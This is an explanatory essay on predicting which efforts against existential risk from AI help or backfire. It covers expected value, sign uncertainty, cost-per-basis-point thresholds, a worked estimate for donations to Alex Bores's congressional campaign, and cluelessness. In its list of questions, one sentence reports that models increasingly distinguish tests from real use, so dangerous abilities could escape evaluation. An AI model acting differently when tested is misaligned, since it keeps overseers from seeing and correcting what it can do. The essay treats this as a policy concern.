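# Predicting what reduces existential risk from AI, and choosing what to do about it

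## From a belief in AI risk to a choice of action

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or will leave humanity permanently and drastically short of what it could have become. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world might end. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do it. Concern about the risk has since spread from philosophy papers to government reports, company policies and law. People who share this concern disagree about what to do. Different people back technical research, regulation, public campaigns, limits on the speed of development, or jobs at the companies that build the most capable systems, and some think the others are making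 matters worse.

### The basic terms

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three classes besides extinction: humanity might survive but never reach mature technology, might reach it in a dismal form that nobody can fix, or might reach it in a good form but later ruin its prospects permanently. For AI, discussion of risks other than extinction mostly concerns loss of control (AI systems act against human wishes in a way that people cannot stop or reverse) and power concentration (a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked power).

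It is still unclear exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice of definition matters in practice because someone who counts a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe has more reason to fear measures that put AI under the control of a few people than someone who counts only extinction.

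In this literature, "risk" means a judgement based on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding whether to run the test could not rule it out.

An intervention is a deliberate effort to lower the risk, such as a research project, a law, a campaign, a grant or a person's decision to take a job. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The patient survives, but with a permanent spinal injury.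 The paramedics would have saved the patient without causing the injury, so the counterfactual effect of the bystander's action is the injury. The same article describes Scared Straight, an American programme for keeping children out of crime. Offending fell among the children who took part, and the programme looked like a success until researchers compared them with a control group, in which offending had fallen faster.

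The sign of an effect is positive if the intervention lowers the risk on balance and negative if it raises it. An intervention backfires when it raises the risk it was meant to lower, or another equally serious one. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. Bad regulation could make conflict between great powers more likely, activists could turn the public against their own cause, weak safety research could create a false sense of security, and technical safety work could speed up AI progress.

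Expected value is the average of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. In 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50. The article treats expected value more as an ideal than as a working method, because explicit estimates are prone to error and omission. It also describes a bet that most people would refuse, even though accepting has the higher expected value, with a 51% chance of making the world's future twice as valuable and a 49% chance of destroying the world.

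Small changes in existential risk attract so much attention because of their expected value. Bostrom supposed in 2013 that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10¹⁶ human lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. People usually cite this calculation as a reason to act. It applies equally to an effort that raises the risk by the same amount, so anyone it persuades should care a great deal about whether an effort lowers the risk or raises it.

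### The steps between the belief and the act

Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, sets a goal but leaves open which actions serve it. Someone who believes the risk is significant still has at least six questions to answer before choosing what to do. A proposed law requiring companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release can serve as an example.

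1. How would the harm come about? A test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon bears on terrorism. It has almost no bearing on a government that uses AI to entrench itself.
2. What would change it? The law helps only if the tests detect the danger and the company then fixes the model or holds it back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models more often distinguish a test from real use than they did a year earlier, so that dangerous abilities could escape notice.
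3. By how much? Many companies already test. Twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, mostly without legal compulsion. The effect of the law is whatever it adds to that.
4. With what side effects? A passed test might reassure legislators more than it should, or the cost of testing might shift development to a place with no such rule.
5. Compared with what else? The staff, money and political attention that the law absorbs could have gone to a different law, or to research.
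6. Done by whom? If an equally able person would otherwise have led the campaign, the person who does lead it adds little.

The last question is easy to neglect. 80,000 Hours observes that total donations stay at a roughly constant share of national income, so a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 has probably diverted most of it from other charities. The fundraiser does good only if the money would have achieved less elsewhere.

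A probability of catastrophe doesn't answer any of the six questions. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in a comment there that policy needs a causal estimate of what an intervention would change, and that it is unclear how a "P(doom)", a person's overall probability of catastrophe from AI, deals with causes. An overall probability already includes the effects of the efforts people are expected to make. In Sharpe's example, if people were sure to spot and divert any large asteroid on course for the Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be very low, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to divert them.

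For the same reason, the size of a risk does not by itself determine its priority. A 20% risk of catastrophe is no reason to make an effort that cannot reduce it, while an effort that halves a 2% risk lowers that risk by one percentage point. Size does matter when an effort removes a fixed share of the risk, since removing a tenth of a 20% risk lowers it by two percentage points and removing a tenth of a 2% risk lowers it by only 0.2. It also matters when an effort requires a lot of resources and someone must decide whether the gain justifies them. In both cases, size matters through an estimate of what the effort does.

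Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, made a historical version of the argument. The Industrial Revolution changed the world enormously, but it is hard to say what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to improve its course in a lasting and foreseeable way. On this account, importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not sufficient. Garfinkel still saw a case for working on AI. There were plausible ways to make a difference, which was more than most fields could offer someone concerned with the far future, and he estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on them with that future in view. His complaint was that the published case for this work skipped the step from importance to leverage.

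### When an effort may help or harm

The simplest way to put an uncertain sign into numbers is to suppose that an effort lowers the risk by an amount m with probability p, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is then

pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m.

Suppose an effort will either lower or raise existential risk by m. If it is certain to help, the expected reduction in risk is m. If the odds that it helps rather than harms are 60/40, the expected reduction is 0.2m, and at 51/49 it is 0.02m. Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, gives roughly 51/49 odds for ambitious work on AI risk. At 50/50 the expected reduction is zero, however large m is. If m is ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), the expected reduction is two basis points at 60/40 and a fifth of a basis point at 51/49.

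So a small change in p can matter as much as a large change in m. An organisation that improved its odds from 51/49 to 60/40 by learning more about its own effects would gain as much in expectation as it would by growing tenfold at 51/49. At 49/51, growth would increase the expected damage.

The model is a simplification that leaves out a good deal, and it assumes that help and harm are equally large. If the help is g and the harm is h, an effort has a positive expected effect only when pg exceeds (1 − p)h. At 60/40, the harm must be less than 1.5 times the help; at 51/49, it must be less than about 1.04 times. The odds are therefore of limited use without the sizes. An effort with a 60% chance of helping is a bad bet if its failures do twice the damage that its successes prevent, and even a 51% chance makes a decent bet if failures are mild. Many efforts may also have no effect at all, which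 shrinks both the expected gain and the expected loss.

The formula also takes p as given, though p may be little more than a guess. If the evidence only narrows p to between 0.45 and 0.65, the expected effect lies between −0.1m and 0.3m, and the formula is not enough to decide whether to proceed.

Effects that nobody has thought of are even harder to account for, because people can estimate p only from the routes to help and harm that they know about. *A brief list* guesses that AI safety work so far has a 60% chance of having been net positive, and adds that this number would shift easily. A reader asked whether the list would grow, and the reply was undecided. People had known of every item on it for several years, which suggests that there may be few new ones left to find, but the range of possible considerations is so vast that a complete list seems unlikely. Unknown effects do not automatically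 count against an effort, since some of them may be good, but they make it hard to defend a figure such as 51% over one such as 49%.

### Why feedback is poor

In most fields, people improve their odds by trying things and watching what happens. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this cannot work for existential risks, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. People would learn little more from surviving. If the next fifty years pass safely, that could be because of a particular law, in spite of it, or because the danger was never as great as people feared.

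Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given safeguard, either. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* describes the basic problem of causal inference as the fact that the same unit never appears both with and without the treatment. Evaluators get around this by comparing groups, as they did with Scared Straight, but there is no second Earth where AI companies went without the safeguard to compare with ours.

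That leaves intermediate signs, such as citations, users, funding or laws passed. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) explains why these can mislead. It treats a project's impact as adoption (whether people take it up) multiplied by effectiveness (whether it lowers the risk once they have). Poor adoption is fairly easy to notice, and a team can respond by changing its product and trying again, but poor effectiveness can go unnoticed for years. The post calls this "hidden failure" and traces it to three sources. The team may have picked a problem with little influence on existential risk, such as fairness, when the main danger is that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. It may have picked a solution that does not solve the problem, such as novel research on the inner workings of models that turns out to be of no practical help. Or it may execute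 a good plan badly.

A business has an easier task because it can succeed through adoption alone and can judge its success by what its customers pay. A safety project must be adopted and must also reduce risk when it is. These two factors multiply, so wide adoption of something harmful spreads the harm. One reader objected that far more people compete for profit than for impact, so good opportunities to reduce the risk may remain unclaimed. That may well be true, but a team could take up such an opportunity and fail without finding out. Brinkman and colleagues give no count of projects that failed in this way, and one would be hard to compile because the teams themselves may not know they failed.

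The best-known chart in AI safety may be an example of this. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, plots the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. The chart is a success by the usual signs, with coverage in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*. In January 2026, two investors at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, also cited METR's measurements in arguing that the performance of AI agents was the exponential curve to bet on. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), by someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite, infers from this that the chart probably drew more money into AI development and, on balance, raised the risk.

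The inference is weak in places. The essay shows that investors used the chart but gives no evidence of what they would have done without it. A reader replied that the chart appeared only in March 2025, too late to influence several earlier generations of models, and that METR also uses the measurements to judge whether new models are dangerous. According to the essay itself, governments also seem to learn from the chart. It is therefore open to dispute whether the chart raises or lowers risk, and more citations would not settle this.

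Laws and company policies raise the same difficulty. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

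Long experience is probably a poor substitute for feedback. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Feeling confident in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is accurate. Some parts of AI safety roughly meet these conditions. For example, a researcher can attack a safeguard a thousand times and count how often it fails. But nobody has had comparable practice judging whether a better safeguard lowers the risk of catastrophe.

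People who take the risk seriously have responded to these difficulties in at least five ways. Some hold that rough estimates are good enough to compare efforts and pick the best. Others think that the net effect of most efforts cannot be known. Critics of the estimates want to base policy on something other than the probability of catastrophe. Advocates of a slowdown or a halt want the most capable systems to be built later, or only once certain conditions are met. Supporters of safety work inside AI companies expect the systems to be built anyway and want careful people to help build them. These groups disagree about whether past safety work made AI more dangerous, how well experts can forecast the effect of a safeguard, and which of their disagreements would change the choice of policy. They also disagree about how to act when others who share the concern disagree, and whether the concern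 is enough to determine anyone's choice of career or cause.

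## The view that effects can be estimated and compared

Anyone who gives money or time to one effort against AI risk rather than another has already compared them. A foundation that gives a research group a million dollars has judged that the group will do more with the money than a campaign for a new law would, even if nobody at the foundation said so. People who favour numerical estimates want that judgement written down as numbers. Others can then dispute a particular number, or substitute their own and see whether the choice changes, which they can't do with a general impression that a project looks promising.

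Few people who hold this view expect precise estimates. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes figures such as "$10 million to this organisation would lower the risk of extinction by so much". GiveWell, an American evaluator, does something similar for global health charities. Michael Dickens, who builds such models, answered that nobody could do it for AI with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough version would need made-up numbers, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

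### Why AI safety has no charity evaluator

Some of the obstacles are inherent in the subject. Claire Zabel, who has worked at GiveWell and on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out in the same discussion that GiveWell relies on studies that take years, in one case eight. A line of AI safety research can come into and go out of fashion in less time than that, and a group that works with one political party can lose much of its expected value in an election. Comparisons with global health also depend on philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

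Other obstacles are social. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, observed that the field is small and close-knit, that opinions of projects travel by word of mouth, and that it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows. Large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses and something to lose. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Manifund has published an analysis of AI safety YouTubers, but in April 2026 it had no others on the way. Outsiders can check few of the estimates that exist, which defeats much of the purpose of making them.

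### How to put a price on a basis point

An estimate usually follows the route by which a project is supposed to work. The estimator guesses the chance of success at each step, then how much a success would lower the risk, and divides the cost by the result:

cost per basis point = cost ÷ (added chance of success × basis points averted by success).

Suppose a $1 million campaign raises a law's chance of passing by five percentage points, and the law would lower existential risk by four basis points. The campaign would reduce the risk by an expected 0.2 basis points, at a cost of $5 million per basis point.

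Whether $5 million is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) reviews ten ways to set a standard. Randomised trials are impossible because they would need more than one world. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, would stop three organisations from each claiming full credit for the same success, but calculating them would require even more worlds. A trial could instead measure an intermediate result, such as whether legislatures pass a law, but most efforts offer too few cases. Training fellowships might offer enough, because an evaluator could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Sempere doubts that many such natural experiments will turn up.

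That leaves methods that depend on judgement. Sempere recommends counting intermediate outputs, such as research papers weighted by quality, and looking for thresholds that make a decision easy. He gives a "maybe" to direct estimates of the risk averted and to surveys of how people value one project against another, and he accepts expert intuition in moderation. Scoring projects on a checklist is worse, because a project with twice the score may not do twice as much good. Following other funders can leave every funder waiting for the others.

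Proposed thresholds differ widely. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively, one answer was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, while Sempere's own, at the time, was upwards of $70 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy has mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Sempere thinks people have confused what a basis point is worth with what a funder should pay for one. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to someone who works better with them, but nobody should pay that much when an excellent pair costs under $500.

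Sempere's own thresholds are about what to pay:

- At about $5.4 million per basis point or less, fund the project enthusiastically. This is roughly what the field would pay if it spent all its money ($3–15 billion) and thereby removed all the risk (7–30%).
- At more than about $3 billion, don't fund it. That is the price of a project employing tens of millions of people for decades to bring the risk from 100% to zero.
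- In between, compare the project with technical safety research. Sempere divides what the field has cost so far by the risk it has averted, which he guesses at between 1 and 200 basis points, and gets a median of about $27 million.

The benchmark for research is less certain than a single figure makes it look. In the same model, the mean price per basis point of risk averted is $94 billion, presumably because the price rises sharply when the field has averted almost no risk. A donor with a fixed sum should care about the average risk removed per dollar, which the model puts at 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. Sempere also counts only the field's benefits, and doubts whether its total effect is positive.

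Some donation advisers also use a threshold. *Stop asking "how good is this" to decide between donation opportunities* gives one team's threshold as roughly $700 million per 1% improvement in the future for political donations and $3 billion for nonprofits. That is $7 million and $30 million per 0.01%, though improving the future is a broader aim than preventing catastrophe.

Writing such figures down lets readers catch mistakes. Sempere cites an illustration by the research group Rethink Priorities in which spending $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%, and converts it to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so those inputs give $133–333 million per basis point.

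### What a seat in Congress might be worth

One unusually complete public estimate concerns an election. In October 2025 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced a run for the US House of Representatives in a Manhattan district. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill covering AI models that cost over $100 million to train. It would require their developers to report safety incidents and follow a safety plan, and bar them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring a hundred people, or of doing a billion dollars' worth of damage.

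Eric Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, called Bores's campaign one of the best opportunities so far for reducing existential risk from AI. One half of his estimate is the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning.

1. A campaign can win one more vote for about $300 of advertising, so $300,000 buys 1,000 votes.
2. There is a 1.6% chance that Bores loses the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, in which case those votes would have won it. (The district is so Democratic that the primary decides the seat.) Each percentage point of winning chance therefore costs $300,000 ÷ 1.6, or about $190,000.
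3. Early money is worth more, because a campaign that looks strong attracts endorsements. Neyman counted launch-day donations 2.5 times and others in 2025 twice, which brings the price down to about $75,000 and $94,000.
4. A well-funded Bores might provoke more spending by his opponents, so each donation loses a tenth of its effect. Dividing by 0.9 gives $83,000 and $104,000, which Neyman rounded to $85,000 and $105,000.

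The other half is what a victory would do. Neyman put the difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise American decisions on AI at 5%. Congress accounts for perhaps a tenth of what the government does that matters here, and Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because about half of his expected influence would come by other routes, such as a later post in the cabinet:

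5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points.

Readers combined the two estimates. At $85,000 per percentage point, a hundred points would notionally cost $8.5 million, and dividing that by two basis points gives $4.25 million per basis point. At $105,000 per percentage point, the result is $5.25 million. Both figures narrowly meet Sempere's threshold for enthusiastic funding. These rates apply to small additional sums, and nobody supposed that $8.5 million would guarantee the seat. On these numbers, a donor who gave the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day would have lowered existential risk by about one part in six million.

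The inputs differ greatly in quality. The turnout estimate is based on records showing that about 90,000 people had voted in each of the district's last few primaries. The 1.6% comes from a statistical model of the vote. The 5%, 10% and 2% are Neyman's judgements, which Neyman invites readers to replace with their own. Neyman based the 2% on expectations that Bores could get money for AI safety into the huge federal spending bills, improve the details of AI legislation, and sponsor a major safety law if the political mood changed.

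The RAISE Act was part of the evidence that Bores could do such things. Neyman predicted that the governor would probably sign it, and she signed a weakened version in December 2025. It is harder to predict whether the Act will make companies do anything they would not have done anyway, because that is less visible than a signing, and harder still to predict whether it will lower the risk of catastrophe. Neyman gave no figure for either effect.

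The estimate reached donors. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, one donor describes reading Neyman's analysis, talking to friends and speaking briefly with Bores.

### Dickens checks the first half

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the election half of the model in November and found its structure very reasonable. His simpler model of the vote assumed a winning margin anywhere from zero to 30 points, a two-thirds chance that Bores finishes in the top two, and an even chance that he comes second if he does. It gives Bores about a 1.2% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, not far from Neyman's 1.6%.

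Dickens's main change was to replace Neyman's single numbers with ranges. Neyman gave a 50% chance that raising the probability of victory by one percentage point would cost between about $40,000 and $170,000 on launch day, which Dickens took to imply $49,000 to $210,000 later in 2025. Dickens's own range was $36,000 to $380,000. If a victory reduces existential risk by two basis points, that is $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. Compared with Sempere's benchmark of $7.4 million for research, the same donation could therefore be an outstanding buy or a mediocre one.

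Most of the spread came from the cost of a vote. Neyman had started with $100, based largely on figures that experts mention casually, and tripled it for New York. A fifteen-minute literature search found a study of elections from 1990 to 2000 that estimated the cost at $145, and an experiment with campaign mail that implied an implausibly low cost. Dickens thought that another five to ten hours of research would narrow the range. Dickens described the multiplier for early money and the discount for provoking opponents as "completely made up", and the discount looked too small.

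The check covered only the steps up to the election. Dickens noted that donors care about the cost of preventing extinction, and that a full model would have to include how representatives change legislation and how legislation changes the risk. The estimates for these later steps are the weakest, and reading more about campaign mail would not improve them.

### How far the answer moves

If the estimate of two basis points is ten times too high, the price rises tenfold, to $42.5–52.5 million. Electing Bores might also raise the risk instead of lowering it, for instance by making AI policy a partisan fight. If there is a 51% chance that his election lowers the risk by two basis points and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the (2p − 1)m formula gives an average reduction of 0.04 basis points.

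| Assumption | Basis points averted by a win | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's figures | 2 | $4.25–5.25 million |
| Effect ten times smaller | 0.2 | $42.5–52.5 million |
| 51% chance of helping, 49% of doing equal harm | 0.04 | about $210–260 million |
| Both | 0.004 | about $2.1–2.6 billion |

With both changes, a donation that looked like a bargain comes close to the $3 billion at which Sempere would reject anything.

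But the discount for harm may not belong in the calculation. Neyman described the two basis points as how much Bores's election would lower the risk, and the whole post as an unbiased best guess. This suggests that the figure already averages over good and bad outcomes. If so, discounting it again counts the harm twice. The post has no separate term for harm except the allowance for opponents' spending, so a reader can't tell how much harm Neyman considered.

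For someone who puts the odds at 51 to 49, a net gain of two basis points requires a swing of 100 basis points, or one percentage point, in either direction. That is a fifth of what Neyman thought was at stake in all of the US government's decisions on AI, and surely too much for one member of the House. A person can therefore hardly believe both the 51% and the two basis points.

### The primary of June 2026

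Neyman returned to the estimate twice before the vote. In December 2025, Neyman rated donations to Bores about 25 times as good as donations to standard AI safety nonprofits, or about ten times as good for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. Combined with the October price, the tenfold ratio implies a cost of roughly $50 million per basis point for those nonprofits, about seven times Sempere's figure for research. Much of Bores's apparent advantage therefore came from Neyman's low rating of the alternatives.

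By April 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), had made Bores its main target. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman raised the estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, in line with prediction markets, and judged that the attacks had helped Bores by bringing favourable coverage. The expected benefit of a victory had also grown, because a win would show other legislators that they could survive such attacks.

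However, Neyman now expected a $3,500 donation to win about five votes, down from twelve, and to raise the chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is nearly $350,000 per percentage point, four times the launch-day price. One reader noticed that the update seemed to treat donations as more valuable while giving a lower figure. Neyman expanded a footnote to explain that the launch-day bonus was gone, a closer race had multiplied the value of a donation by about 1.5, and heavier spending by everyone had divided it by about 2.5.

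Bores lost on 23 June. CBS News projected the result in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026), and Lasher, another state legislator, finished with 39% of the vote. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favouring AI regulation, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against him. City & State (2026), citing a Politico tally, puts the figures at about $18 million and $8 million. Lasher also had help, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

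### What the loss can and cannot show

Neyman had always said that Bores would probably lose, so the loss is only weak evidence against his estimate. Suppose a sceptic had given Bores a 5% chance of winning, where Neyman gave him 20%. The probability of a loss was then 95% by the sceptic's estimate and 80% by Neyman's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by about 54 to 46.

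Some of the same donors had backed a losing candidate before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had strong support among effective altruists, lost a House primary in Oregon by 38% to 19%. *Shouldn't we know better than to update in retrospect* objects to drawing conclusions from one such result. A reply in the same exchange accepted that donating had been reasonable but raised concerns about how the donors had collectively reached their decision. Two losses are too few to show whether forecasts of candidates' chances are accurate. If the people who recommend candidates published a probability for each, a few dozen races would show whether those given a 20% chance win about a fifth of the time.

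The campaign does provide evidence about particular inputs. At the launch-day rate, $19 million would have raised the chance of winning by more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible, so the rate can hold only for small sums in a race without much other money. Neyman had expected the industry to spend millions against Bores, but seems to have underestimated how much money the race as a whole would attract. The discount for provoking opponents may even have had the wrong sign. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Nobody can test this by rerunning the race without the attack ads. Calvin and Neyman both favour AI safety laws, but neither had an obvious reason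 to credit an opponent with helping.

Lasher's record matters more. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after the primary he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores was still pressing for AI regulation in September, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*. The counterfactual effect of electing Bores depends on who would have won instead, but Neyman's 2% is an estimate for "having Bores in Congress", with nothing subtracted for a rival with similar views. If Lasher would do half as much for AI safety as Bores, electing Bores was worth one basis point instead of two, and each basis point cost donors twice as much. Donors could have looked up Lasher's position in October 2025, and his conduct in office would test it further.

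Neyman's fear that a defeat would frighten other politicians can also be partly checked. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Bores himself had warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers. So far the signs are mixed. Neyman's contacts in Washington said in April that the intimidation was working. But on the day Bores lost, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill won his race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

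None of this is direct evidence about the two-basis-point figure. Bores never took the seat, so nobody will see what he would have done in it. If he had won, donors could have counted his bills and budget lines, but those counts would not have changed the 5% and 10% figures.

### Whether a guess is better than no number

Critics can fairly object that the estimate is no more reliable than its weakest input. Multiplying careful estimates of turnout and the cost of votes by a guess about how much one person can improve Congress produces another guess, which people may trust too much because it looks rigorous. Sempere concedes part of this, acknowledging that someone who tries to estimate effects all the way to existential risk moves from scientific practice to subjective belief, may not convince anyone else, and may not trust the result either.

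Defenders answer that leaving the number out only hides the guess. A donor who turns Bores down in favour of a research group still has a view about what a seat in Congress is worth, and so does one who gives to him because he seems impressive. Because the guess was written down, Dickens could check half of the model in a short post, and anyone can see that the other half should have included a rival who co-sponsored the same law.

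This reply is right about hidden guesses, but it doesn't make the written ones any better. An estimate is most useful when large changes in its inputs wouldn't change the choice, which isn't clearly true here. At the launch-day price, giving to Bores beats Sempere's $7.4 million benchmark for research only if his election averts more than about 1.15 basis points, so halving Neyman's figure would reverse the choice. Against the advisers' $30 million for nonprofits, about 0.3 basis points would be enough, so Neyman's figure could be six times too high and the choice would stay the same. The estimate narrows the donor's question, but nobody has the data to answer it.

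Neel Nanda, who also contributed to the discussion Trazzi started, suggested a more modest use for such figures. Estimators could work out what an extra million dollars would achieve under one set of assumptions about AI, then repeat the exercise for rival assumptions. Donors could look up the estimate for the view closest to their own. They would still have to decide which view to accept, and Nanda thought any estimate that ignored those fundamental disagreements was "pretty doomed".

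## The view that the net effect of most efforts cannot be known

Neyman's estimate for the Bores campaign rested on a guess that one legislator would make Congress 2% better on AI. Readers who found 2% too high could use a smaller number. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers make a more basic objection: nobody has good enough grounds to think the effect would be positive at all. If they are right, more research into the price of a vote won't help. They call this predicament cluelessness, meaning that a person has no sufficient reason to think an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

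Being clueless differs from thinking that the odds are even. Someone who gives an effort exactly a 50% chance of helping has a definite opinion, and any small extra reason would lead them to support or oppose it. A clueless person thinks the evidence supports 50% no better than it supports 45% or 60%.

### Consequences nobody can trace

The modern argument goes back to the philosopher James Lenman, who published it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of how good their consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument that many important acts affect which people come to exist, and that a great many trivial acts lead to acts that do. On this argument, the consequences of such acts are enormous and untraceable, so the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total.

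*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes how a small act can change who is born. Someone stops to help an old lady across the road, which slightly delays both of them and the people they hold up on their way home. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to make it a different child. Everything that child does in life is then partly a consequence of stopping to help. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a report by a priest, Max Tremmel, that his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

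Greaves thinks such effects grow with time rather than fade, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act increases with each generation. The good and bad effects also do not cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. For 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, far more than a foreseeable benefit of one unit. Greaves accepts that a judgement based on foreseeable effects will match the actual outcome only about half the time.

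People have to choose by expected consequences, however, and there the cancelling does work. Let q be the probability that helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century whom not helping would have avoided. Let r be the probability of the reverse, and v the harm such a dictator would do. This possibility changes the expected value of helping by

(r − q)v.

For every story in which helping the old lady produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. So q equals r, and the term is zero however large v is. The choice then depends only on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless.

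Lenman had rejected this solution because it needs a principle of indifference, a rule that gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The rule can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, if the possibilities are red and not red, or one tenth, if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the rule. Medical trials also rely on some version of it, since their statistics start from "flat" assumptions about what a drug does.

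*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and other cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes. Others think Lenman's conclusion was too strong even without that distinction. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, points out that saving a life is very important in absolute terms, even if there are larger stakes we can't see. That is a fair answer to the comparison with a drop in the ocean, but it gives less support to efforts against existential risk, whose whole purpose is to affect those larger stakes.

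### When the reasons conflict

The mirror stories no longer apply once someone has real reasons on both sides. Greaves describes a second kind of case, "complex" cluelessness, in which there are some reasons to think that the less foreseeable consequences of one act tend to be much better, some reasons to think the same of the other act, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Greaves's example is a charity that hands out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the children's lives that the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The arguments are not symmetrical, since one side appeals to strained resources and the other to the inventions that larger populations produce, and neither body of evidence shows how to weigh it against the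 other. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require a probability of exactly one half just because the arguments are inconclusive.

Much of AI policy has the same structure. Restricting frontier AI to two or three companies lowers the risk of losing control, because the companies are easier to supervise and can more easily agree not to race. But it also puts a powerful technology in very few hands, which has historically gone badly. How to weigh these effects depends on the size of each danger. In *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, the interviewer Rob Wiblin observes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two, a five-hundredfold range with no counterpart in the example of the old lady.

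### A set of probabilities instead of one

To describe complex cases, Greaves tentatively replaces the single probability with a set containing every probability that the evidence leaves equally well supported. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. A person who has them can't simply maximise expected value, because an act has a different expected value under each member of the set. Mogensen therefore examines what decision theorists call the maximality rule, which demands unanimity:

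prefer A to B only if the expected value of A is higher than that of B under every probability in the set.

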